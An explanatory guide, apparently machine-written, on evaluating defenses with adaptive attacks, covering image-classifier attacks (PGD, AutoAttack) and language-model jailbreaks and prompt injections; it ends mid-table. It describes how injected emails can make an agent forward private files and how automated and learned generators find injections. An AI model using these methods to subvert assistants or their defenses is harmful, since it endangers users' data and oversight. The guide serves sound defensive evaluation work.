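# Testing a Defended Model with at Least Three Adaptive Attacks, One Built Against Its Own Mechanism

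## Robustness claims, threat models and adaptive attackers

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. Consider a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as dogs, trucks and airplanes. It may label 95% of ordinary photographs correctly. An attacker can still make it label a dog as a truck by shifting each pixel by an amount too small to notice, and this works on nearly every photograph if the classifier is undefended.

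A language-model assistant that reads its user's email and can send replies may face two kinds of attacker. In a jailbreak, the user looks for a wording that gets the assistant to do something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a stranger might send an email with instructions buried in the text that cause the assistant to forward private files to the stranger. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by whose intent the attacker works against, the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

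A defense is anything a developer adds to or changes in a model or its surroundings to make hostile inputs fail. It might be extra training, a filter that cleans up images before classification, or a second model that screens incoming email. The defended model is the original model together with every part of the defense, and this whole system is what an attacker faces. People who propose a defense usually report a number for how well it works. For a classifier, this is robust accuracy, the share of test cases it still gets right under attack. For a language model, it is more often the attack success rate, the share of test cases on which the attack achieves its goal. Both numbers depend heavily on who attacked the model and how hard they tried.

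### Threat models

A robustness number means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense itself. They argue that without one, either no experiment could prove the robustness claim wrong or a trivial one would.

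Attackers' goals vary. An attacker on the photograph classifier may accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or may want a specific one, such as "truck" (a targeted attack). The owner of a malware detector cares about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and hardly cares about harmless programs that are flagged as malicious.

The threat model must limit the attacker's capabilities, because otherwise the attacker could replace the photograph of the dog with one of a truck. For images, the limit is usually a maximum distance from the original. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common rule lets the attacker change each value by at most 0.031, about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. This is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value. Carlini and colleagues concede that such bounds match real threats poorly, but they keep them because the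 bounds are precise and because a defense that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. An attack that exceeds the stated limit may reveal something useful about the system, but it does not disprove the robustness claim.

Text has no such convenient measure of distance. For the email assistant, the threat model should state which text the attacker can write and how many tries the attacker gets. The number of tries can matter more than anything else. VentureBeat reported figures for one prompt-injection attack from the system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In a constrained coding environment, the attack failed on all 200 attempts. Against the same model operating a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By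 the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Any of these figures could be reported as the model's vulnerability to prompt injection, and each would be correct for its own threat model.

Threat models usually distinguish two levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and can compute anything from them. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. For language models, Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further, because some services return a probability for each possible next word and others return only the finished text. Some threat models fall between white-box and black-box. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests agents that browse the web for a user against an attacker who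 knows the defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its weights. Its stated exclusions include pixel-level changes and a compromised browser.

A good claim states all this in one sentence, so that others can try to refute it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives a good example, a claim of 90% accuracy against an attacker with full white-box access, for distortions of at most 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm.

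### The worst case, and why an attack only bounds it

With the threat model fixed, there is a definite quantity to measure. For a classifier $f$ it is the worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\;\max_{x'\,:\;\mathcal{D}(x,x')\,\le\,\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ is its true label, and $x'$ is any altered version whose distance $\mathcal{D}$ from the original is at most $\epsilon$. The loss $L$ grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The maximum is the loss on the most damaging permitted version of a photograph, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over photographs. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of photographs that the classifier mislabels under at least one permitted change. One minus that share is the true robust accuracy.

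The average is easy to estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand photographs, but the maximum is hard. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. If each number can move up to 8 steps either way, it has 17 possible values, so a single photograph has about 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions. That number has nearly 3,800 digits, so nobody can check every version. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

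Testers therefore search for a bad $x'$ with an attack, a procedure that starts from $x$ and may or may not find the worst one. If the attack finds a misclassified image, the classifier is not robust on that photograph, since anyone can feed it the same image. A search that finds nothing shows only that this attack failed, and a misclassified image may still exist.

Suppose an attack makes a model misclassify 300 of 1,000 photographs. The model's robust accuracy on that set is then at most 70%. If a different attack succeeds on 200 of the remaining 700, robust accuracy is at most 50%. More attacks can lower this figure but never raise it, which is why Carlini and colleagues say that attacks give an upper bound on robustness. Attacks cannot measure how far the true value lies below that bound.

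Some methods instead prove a lower bound on robustness, and Carlini and colleagues prefer them where they apply. As of 2019, though, they mostly required specially designed networks, they covered only the specific examples checked, and they often certified robustness orders of magnitude below what the best unproven defenses appeared to have.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard search for image classifiers is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack, and most of the adaptive attacks on image defenses are modifications of it. It relies on the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that pixel changes. A white-box attacker can compute it exactly. From a random starting point inside the permitted region,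 PGD repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

Each pixel moves by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Then $\Pi$, the projection, pulls any pixel that has strayed outside the permitted region back to its edge. (The name says descent although the loss climbs. Descending on the negative of the loss comes to the same thing.)

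A two-pixel image is enough to illustrate the search. Suppose the original is (0.50, 0.20), with a limit of 0.03 per pixel and a step of 0.01. The first pixel can then range from 0.47 to 0.53 and the second from 0.17 to 0.23. The search starts at (0.52, 0.18), where the gradient is (0.8, −0.3). The step uses only the gradient's signs, so the first pixel goes up by 0.01 and the second goes down by 0.01, giving (0.53, 0.17). If the gradient there is (0.5, 0.1), both pixels go up, giving (0.54, 0.18). The first pixel is now outside its range, so the projection clips it back to 0.53. The search continues from (0.53, 0.18), typically for a hundred or a thousand steps, and testers often repeat the run from several random starting points.

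To test how well PGD finds the maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images per dataset. The runs ended in many different places, but their final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They did not rule out isolated points with far higher loss that gradient methods would struggle to find. The conjecture has held up reasonably well for their own defense, which trains the classifier on PGD's adversarial examples. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. Athalye and colleagues broke most of the other defenses they examined but could not invalidate this claim.

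When a defense changes the network in a way that makes the gradient unreliable, PGD stalls or steps in the wrong directions and misses adversarial examples that still exist. An off-the-shelf run then gives high robust accuracy, but an attacker who knows how the defense affects the gradient can often get around the defense.

### What the attacker may be assumed to know

Security engineers have long assumed that an attacker knows nearly everything about a system. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows its full design and only the key is secret. Designs leak, and attackers can buy, steal or guess them. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, arguing that a defender cannot reasonably expect the algorithm to stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access to the model.

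Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret from the attacker under two conditions. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, as with a password, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers drawn for every input meet both conditions, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A single fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A language model's hidden instructions also seem doubtful under the second condition, because the model receives them with every query and may repeat them.

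*AgentShield* (2026) is a useful example because its defense seems to depend on a secret. It plants fake tools among the real ones that an AI agent can use, and treats any call to a fake tool as a sign that an attacker has taken control. The fake tools' names are easy to replace, but the evaluation also covers the case where they leak. It divides its 48 attacks into three tiers by what the attacker knows: only that some defense exists, the exact names of the fake tools, or all three layers of the defense. None of the attacks evaded detection on the commercial models, and seven attempts did on open-source ones. Because the tests include attackers who know all three layers, readers can see that the result does not depend on the attacker's ignorance.

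The attacker's computing power should be treated the same way as the attacker's knowledge. Athalye and colleagues see no point in limiting the attacker to a few thousand search steps. If an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find on one classifier and one second on another, the first is no more robust than the second. Nasr and colleagues make the same argument for language models and add that a defense that can be broken in a day on a rented cluster lacks the computational hardness that protects a cipher.

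### How adaptive attacks became the norm

An attacker who knows how a defense works will use that knowledge. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified, with knowledge of the defense and restricted only by the threat model. If the defenders patch the defense after seeing the attack, the patched version is a new defense and needs a new attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the last adaptive attack of an evaluation to a final score on test data, which a researcher must not tune against.

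Carlini (2018) gives an analogy with ciphers in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*. Rot-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, so shifting every letter back by 13 breaks it. Changing the cipher to shift by 14 places would completely defeat that attack without making the cipher any more secure.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten of the published detection methods they tested. One of these methods retrained a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs. When Carlini and Wagner built their examples against the original network, as an attacker unaware of the defense would, the retrained network flagged 98.5% of them. They then adapted simply by running the same attack on the retrained network. It succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew only from 2.05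 to 2.26 on their distance measure.

Carlini and Wagner included an attacker unaware of the defense to show that several defenses failed even against such a weak opponent. Others then cited their paper to justify testing against only that attacker. According to the 2019 guidelines, Carlini and Wagner regretted not warning against this.

Proposers of defenses quickly began trying adaptive attacks after that. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share who had done so was close to zero among defenses examined in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. "Nearly all" slightly overstates the last figure, since Carlini (2020), in a blog post about the same project, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, says that three of its thirteen papers had no such attack. The project still broke all thirteen defenses.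 Many of the proposers had reused an attack that was adaptive against an earlier defense without asking what the new defense called for.

Nasr and colleagues judged that by 2025, defenses for language models were being tested less well than defenses for image classifiers had been a decade earlier. They wrote that testers usually either replayed a static attack set, which is a fixed list of prompts that had worked on older models, or ran a generic optimization attack with little compute. As evidence that this testing was inadequate, they broke twelve published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time.

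Papers from 2026 reflect this correction. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which attacks and rebuilds a jailbreak defense, calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims about language models. Developers have responded too, and one Anthropic system card has a section on robustness against adaptive attackers. There is still no agreement on how much adaptive testing is enough. *SpanGuard* (2026) tests a prompt-injection defense with two search strategies that learn from the defense's responses. One succeeded 12.9% of the time and the other never did, so testing with only the second would have made the defense look perfect. Both strategies rewrite the injected text using feedback from the same defense, so a strict reader might count them as one attack run in two ways.

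### A working rule

These arguments support attacking the whole defended model with at least three distinct adaptive attacks, including at least one built against the mechanism the defense relies on, before claiming that the defense works.

"Whole" means that an attack counts only if the same attempt succeeds against every part of the system. An email that gets past the screening model but doesn't change what the assistant does is a failed attack, and so is one that would have changed the assistant's behavior but never reached it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* scores attacks this way, requiring the attacker both to achieve the harmful action and to evade the defense. Careless defenders sometimes break the same rule by testing a filter by itself and reporting the filter's score.

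Close variants of the same attack do not count as "distinct". The basic iterative method, another well-known image attack, differs from PGD in little more than the random starting point, so Carlini and colleagues see little value in running both. Six such variants are weaker evidence than two attacks that search in different ways. An attack run with its default settings is not "adaptive", however strong its reputation, because its developers tuned those settings on other defenses.

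At least one attack must target the defense's own mechanism because of what Tramèr and colleagues call an informal no-free-lunch theorem: for any given attack, somebody can build a defense that stops it and is still not robust. Passing a list of known attacks is therefore only a sanity check. Tramèr and colleagues say the main effort should go into attacks that find and target the defense's weakest links. For the email screen, somebody has to work out what the screening model detects and then write injections that lack it.

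The number three has less support in the guidelines than the rest of the recommendation. The guidelines call for a range of sufficiently different attacks and serious effort against the specific defense, but none sets a total. The 2019 checklist comes closest. For image classifiers, it recommends the strongest gradient-based attack, at least one attack that works without gradients, and one that sees only the final label, for a total of three. But it offers these largely as ways to detect gradient masking, and it warns against following the list mechanically. Three is best treated as a practical minimum. If a single attack fails, the defense may be strong or the attack may be flawed. A second attack of a different kind can reveal such a flaw, and a third gives some protection if one of the first two turns out to be flawed or to duplicate the other.

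*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how modest a claim has to be when a defense is tested with fewer than three adaptive attacks. In its defense, a model rechecks its answer using a caption of the accompanying image. The evaluators built two attacks against the recheck and ran them on one model with 50 test cases. On one type of jailbreak, the stronger attack raised the success rate from 6% to 24%, compared with 78% with no defense. The evaluators concluded that the mechanism "is not trivially bypassed" and stated that this was not evidence of robustness.

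The minimum of three adaptive attacks applies only to those who claim robustness. As Athalye and colleagues observe, an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists. A critic who finds a single working attack within the threat model has refuted the claim and doesn't need to find a second.

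## Choosing attacks that fail for different reasons

Three attacks test a defense better than one only if no single property of the defense, other than real robustness, can stop all three. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel so coarsely that the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD and every other attack that relies on the gradient then have no direction to follow, so running five of them would produce the same false robustness figure five times. An attack that tries random changes and keeps the helpful ones does not use the gradient, so it may still find images the model misclassifies. That attack can fail for other reasons, so choosing attacks starts with knowing what besides real robustness can stop each kind.

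### Families of attack

Gradient-based attacks such as PGD need the model's weights and an unbroken chain of differentiable operations from the input to the loss. Carlini and colleagues consider them by far the most powerful family, because the gradient carries much more information about the model than its output does. Gradient masking stops these attacks by making the gradient useless, but the model isn't robust because the adversarial examples still exist. Rounding is one cause, and training against a weak one-step attack can be another, since it may leave the classifier with gradients that point in unhelpful directions near each image. The same one-step attack then fails at test time, which is why Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defense only with the attack its developers trained it on.

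Gradient methods also exist for text. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), for example, uses the gradient to improve a string of characters that the attacker appends to a request. These methods are harder to use on AI agents, because an agent alternates between writing text and calling tools, and no gradient passes through a tool call. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how developers find prompt injections and train against them, left out gradient attacks for this reason.

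Score-based attacks need only the model's confidence in each answer. Some of them estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and watching how the confidence changes. A full estimate takes two queries for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, or 6,144 queries for a single step. Others skip the gradient and search at random. Carlini and colleagues say that totals above 100,000 queries are not unusual. A defense can stop these attacks by rounding or hiding its confidence values, but the adversarial examples still exist. Randomness in the model also stops many of them, because the attacker cannot tell whether a small change in confidence came from the new pixels or from chance.

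Decision-based attacks use only the model's final answer. The best known, the Boundary Attack, starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, usually one far from the original. It then takes random steps that bring the image closer to the original and discards any step after which the model answers correctly. Carlini and colleagues report that it often finds changes as small as the best white-box attacks do, but needs many more queries. Hiding confidence values doesn't hinder the attack, but random defenses do, since a label that flips by chance makes the boundary appear to be in the wrong place. A cap on queries will also stop it, but then the robustness claim covers only attackers who stay under the cap.

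A transfer attack builds adversarial examples against a substitute model and then tries them on the defended model. This works because different models often err on the same inputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute as similar as possible to the defended model, such as an undefended version trained on the same data, and examples that the substitute gets wrong with high confidence. Masked gradients in the defended model don't block the attack, because the search doesn't use them. But the attack fails whenever the two models err on different inputs. That can happen for reasons unrelated to robustness, so a badly chosen substitute can make a fragile model look safe. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) found in *RobustBench* that examples built on robust classifiers transferred poorly to ordinary ones.

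An attack's success rate can drop steeply on language models it wasn't optimized against. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested an attack called DSN, using suffixes they had optimized on two open models. It worked on 93% of harmful requests to Vicuna and 97% to Llama 2. On models not used in the optimization, its success rate ranged from 94% for GPT-3.5 down to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4. The 2% is weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 is robust, because another attack in the same study reached 60% on it.

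Automated prompt search uses a language model to write candidate prompts and a judge, usually another model, to score the target's responses. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, the judge scores the results, and the search drops the weakest versions and writes new variations of the rest. Genetic search keeps a varied population of prompts and derives new ones from it over many generations. He and colleagues allowed each method about 250 attempts per task. Because the judge can score partial progress, these searches can improve even when the target returns only its final text. They stall when the scores stop tracking progress. For example, if a defense answers every suspicious prompt with the same stock refusal, the judge can't rank the prompts, even though a working one may exist.

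A learned prompt generator does most of its searching in advance. Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model until it writes prompts that work across many tasks. In the method that He and colleagues describe, the generator writes a group of candidates for one task. Each candidate earns a reward $r$ of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and training makes the generator more likely to write candidates with a positive advantage:

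$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one candidate out of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the generator learns nothing. A defense that blocks nearly all of the generator's early attempts can therefore halt the training without being robust. *PISmith* (2026), which introduces a generator of the same name, treats these sparse rewards as the main difficulty in attacking strong defenses and adds incentives to keep exploring. An earlier generator, RL-Hammer, trains on defended and undefended targets together so that some attempts succeed.

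Human attackers need time, access and a reason to persist. They read the responses, guess what the defense is doing and switch to a different idea when one stops working. They have broken language-model defenses that held up against automated search. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of prompt-injection methods, summarizes an earlier study that sorted practitioners' approaches into twelve strategies and 35 techniques. Most of the techniques are ways to construct a prompt, such as encoding or rewording it, but others are ways to search, such as regenerating the response until one works. People may give up on a defense just because it is slow or gives little feedback. They are also unlikely to think of the near-gibberish suffixes that gradient methods produce, so they may miss that kind of weakness.

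### When two attacks count as distinct

Attacks can differ in the information they use, their objective and their search method. To decide whether two attacks are distinct, a tester can write down all three for each attack, then try to name one property of the model, other than robustness itself, that would stop only the first attack and another that would stop only the second. If nobody can name both properties, the two should count as one attack.

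By this test, the Basic Iterative Method and PGD count as one attack, because no plausible defense stops PGD and leaves the other working. They differ in little more than PGD's random start, which helps when the gradient is misleading at the original image. That is a reason to run PGD instead of the Basic Iterative Method, but there is no reason to run both.

Two attacks that differ in only one respect may still fail for different reasons. Two runs of PGD with different loss functions use the same information and the same search, yet one can fail completely where the other succeeds. TAP and genetic search differ only in their search method, but both depend on a judge's scores, so the stock refusal would stall both. TAP and a skilled person are a stronger pair, because the person can notice that the refusals carry no information and try something else.

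### AutoAttack as a designed set

AutoAttack is the best-known set of complementary attacks for image classifiers. Croce and Hein (2020) assembled it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* to run on any classifier without tuning. It has four attacks, and the classifier is counted as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

The first is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Croce and Hein had found that PGD often fails because its fixed step size is badly chosen. APGD starts with large steps, twice the permitted change per pixel for the ℓ∞ norm, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, the first checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57. APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or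 if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. With the usual loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 classifiers.

That usual loss is cross-entropy. A classifier gives each class $i$ a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. If $y$ is the true class and $p_y$ the probability the classifier gives it, the loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

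PGD can fail with the cross-entropy loss because the loss depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose a classifier has four classes with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The probability of that class is about 0.86, and the gradient is informative. If all the logits are multiplied by 100, the classifier makes the same decisions on every image, but the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to 1. The gradient of the loss is then zero, so PGD stops changing the image. Croce and Hein found a published model with this problem. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work much better.

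The second attack is APGD with a loss designed to avoid this failure, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here $m$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. In the example, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1), or −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after the multiplication by 100, because the factor cancels. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to raise the logit of one chosen wrong class $t$ above that of the true class:

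$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)}$$

The denominator now includes the fourth-largest logit, $s_4$, because the old denominator would keep the loss at exactly −1 whenever the target class ranked third. The attack runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

The third attack, FAB, instead looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. It repeatedly approximates the boundary between two classes as flat and moves toward it. It uses the gradients of the logits rather than those of a loss, and Croce and Hein included it partly because it had worked on some models with masked gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, is score-based and uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

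Croce and Hein tested four CIFAR-10 defenses, proposed by Pang, Chan, Xiao and Mądry, each with colleagues, and the results show why the mix of attacks matters. The numbers are the percentages of photographs each classifier still labeled correctly after changes of about 8/255 per pixel.

| Defense | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
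| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |

A tester who ran only APGD with cross-entropy on the first defense would have reported 89% robust accuracy for a classifier whose actual robust accuracy was zero. FAB achieved nothing against the third defense, where the attack that had the least information about the model did best. On the fourth, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same robust accuracy, as they should when a defense does not interfere with gradients. Robust accuracy against all the attacks combined can be lower than against any one of them because they succeed on partly different photographs.

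On 49 classifiers without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and by more than 10 percentage points in 13. In the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the one the classifier's developers had obtained with a far more compute-intensive attack using 180 restarts. Targeted DLR was the most dependable of AutoAttack's four attacks. It was never more than 12 points worse than the best single attack on a model, whereas each of the other three was at least 59 points worse on at least one model.

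Not every model needs all four of AutoAttack's attacks. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) ran different combinations of them on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. On three ordinary robust models, adding FAB and Square after the two APGD attacks raised the attack success rate by at most 0.2 points, while the number of queries per photograph more than quadrupled. On a fourth model, known to obscure its gradients, Square raised the success rate from about 76% to 86%. They conclude that the extra attacks add too little on standard models to justify the extra queries. That is fair advice for ranking familiar kinds of model, but someone testing a new defense does not yet know which kind it is, so Square is worth including.

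AutoAttack remains the common reference. The public leaderboard of robust classifiers described in *RobustBench* uses it as its standard test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls it the standard tool. Even so, Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to attack the leaderboard's entries with adaptive attacks, and they list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. One reason is that developers might tune new defenses, knowingly or not, to survive AutoAttack's four attacks. Another is that AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples. Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for their defense, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues then ran Square with 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient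 attacks achieved.

The leaderboard also excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, contain random components, or solve an optimization problem for every input, because no standard attack tests them reliably. Many proposed defenses fall into one of these groups. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense. With its fixed settings, AutoAttack is not adaptive, so it does not count toward the three adaptive attacks. However, a tester can make any of its component attacks adaptive by rebuilding it around the defense.

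### Representatives for language models

Language-model testers have no widely accepted equivalent of AutoAttack, and they face a long list of published jailbreaks. Luo and Han offer a systematic way to shorten that list. They sorted 19 single-message attacks into five groups: suffixes transferred from other models, demands about the style of the output, fictional personas, disguises such as a coding task, and prompts written by another language model. They then ran every attack on six undefended models with 100 harmful requests and picked the most effective attacks from each group.

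Within a group, every attack got the same number of queries per request, from 5 for personas to 80 for model-written prompts. A request counted as jailbroken if any of those queries worked. Equal budgets matter because repeating a request can be enough to jailbreak a model, so an attack can look better designed than it is if it gets more tries. Vicuna complied with 58% of the harmful requests when Luo and Han sent each one unmodified up to 5 times, and with 98% when they sent it up to 80 times. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists uneven computing budgets, mismatched models and unverified implementations among the common faults of robustness tests for image attacks.

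The selection left five representative attacks. Two of them, DSN and Adaptive, were transferred suffixes, and they show the value of including complementary attacks from the same group. Adaptive succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama 2 and 100% to Llama 3.1, while DSN succeeded on 97% and 30%, respectively. None of the five came from the persona group. Its three attacks worked on at most 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, less often than asking plainly, probably because developers have trained newer models to resist those well-known personas.

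This procedure suits Luo and Han's purpose of comparing 15 defenses fairly, but is less suited to supporting a robustness claim. They acknowledge that choosing attacks on undefended models may miss those that target a specific defense, and explain that choosing them on the defended models could look like picking attacks to make particular defenses look bad. This concern doesn't apply to a claim about a single defense, which should be tested with attacks chosen to hurt that defense. The five representatives are useful starting points from different groups, though the tester still has to adapt them. The set also has no multi-turn conversations or human attackers.

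### Thousands of prompts, a few attacks

He et al. found that a collection of thousands of attack prompts, whose size developers often cite as evidence of thorough testing, may contain very few different attacks. They ran the two learned generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 agent tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to resist each collection, and attacked the resulting models with three methods that neither collection included.

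Training on PISmith's injections, the larger collection, gave a weaker defense than training on RL-Hammer's. The most effective of the three new attacks succeeded on 47.5% of test tasks after training on PISmith's collection and 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's, or 19 and 11 of 40 tasks (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). He and colleagues had chosen those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The same pattern appeared in three of the four combinations of model and training method, while in the fourth PISmith's collection did slightly better. The sample is small, but it casts doubt on the assumption that more successful attacks mean broader coverage.

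He and colleagues blame repetition, at least in part. A generator that finds one effective trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, gets full reward for using it on every task. Both generators include incentives for variety, but these measure differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their generator met these incentives by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. Two injections can also share almost no words and still rely on the same trick, because names, addresses and account numbers make up so much of the text.

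He and colleagues counted attack strategies rather than wordings. They had a language model describe how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out the details of the task, and reduced these descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies. Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a set of unfamiliar injections. The grade should keep rising if a generator keeps discovering useful strategies. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B it leveled off near 0.20, and for PISmith it stalled or fell after the early rounds. A generator that earned extra reward for strategies missing from the list reached about 0.60. The grades depend on the judgment of language models and on one family of unfamiliar injections, so they are better for comparing collections than for measuring how complete each one is.

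*AutoPI* (2026) also treats variety of technique as something to report, and notes that most earlier injection tools optimized for success but not for variety. Testers can group successful prompts by how they work and publish the number of groups. Ten thousand prompts that all work by stating that a task is finished amount to one attack, because a filter for that statement would stop all of them.

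### Selecting three attacks for one defense

A tester can choose the attacks one at a time. The first should target the defense's own mechanism. The tester then asks what causes other than robustness could make that attack fail, and picks a second attack that those causes would not stop. The third should not be stopped by any such cause that could stop both of the first two.

In an invented defense for the photograph classifier, a filter shrinks each incoming photograph by a random amount and adds a little random noise, drawing fresh random numbers every time. The classifier labels the filtered photograph, and a detector scores it between 0 and 1 for signs of tampering. The system rejects any photograph that scores above 0.5. The attacker has full white-box access, knows how the filter draws its random numbers, and may change each pixel by up to 8/255. To succeed, the attacker needs a photograph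 that gets a wrong label and passes the detector on the same try. RobustBench would not accept this system because of its randomness, so an ordinary AutoAttack run would be weak evidence of robustness.

The first attack is PGD on the entire system, with an objective that covers both parts:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[L\big(f(r(x')),y\big)-\lambda\, d\big(r(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is one random setting of the filter, $f$ the classifier and $d$ the detector's score. At each step, the attack estimates the average from, say, 20 settings of the filter. It searches for a photograph that fools both the classifier and the detector at once under most settings. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two goals. If it is too small, the detector catches everything, and if it is too large, the label never changes. The attack could also fail because the detector's score is so close to 0 or 1 that its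 gradient vanishes.

A random search modeled on Square Attack is a good second choice because it avoids both problems: it has no gradient to vanish and no $\lambda$ to set. It starts from the original photograph, which passes the detector, and tries random patches. It keeps a patch only if the classifier's average confidence in the true label falls and the average detector score stays below 0.5. Croce and Hein adapted Square to random classifiers in a similar way, averaging over 20 runs for each candidate and cutting the search to 1,000 steps, for a total of 20,000 runs per photograph. However, both attacks rely on averages over 20 random settings. If the filter is noisy enough, those averages will be too inaccurate to guide either attack.

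The third attack should therefore search without randomness. The tester removes the filter and builds adversarial examples against the undefended classifier and a substitute detector trained to give smoothly varying scores. The tester pushes these examples well past the point where the label changes, to give them a better chance of surviving the filter, and then submits them to the real system. This attack may fail because the filter blurs away the changes or because the real detector responds to different signs of tampering. The first two attacks do not have these weaknesses, since they search through the real filter and detector.

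| Attack | Information used | What could stop it short of robustness | Gap it fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the whole system | Gradients of the classifier, detector and filter | Vanishing gradients, a bad choice of λ, very noisy averages | Tests the filter and detector together with full knowledge |
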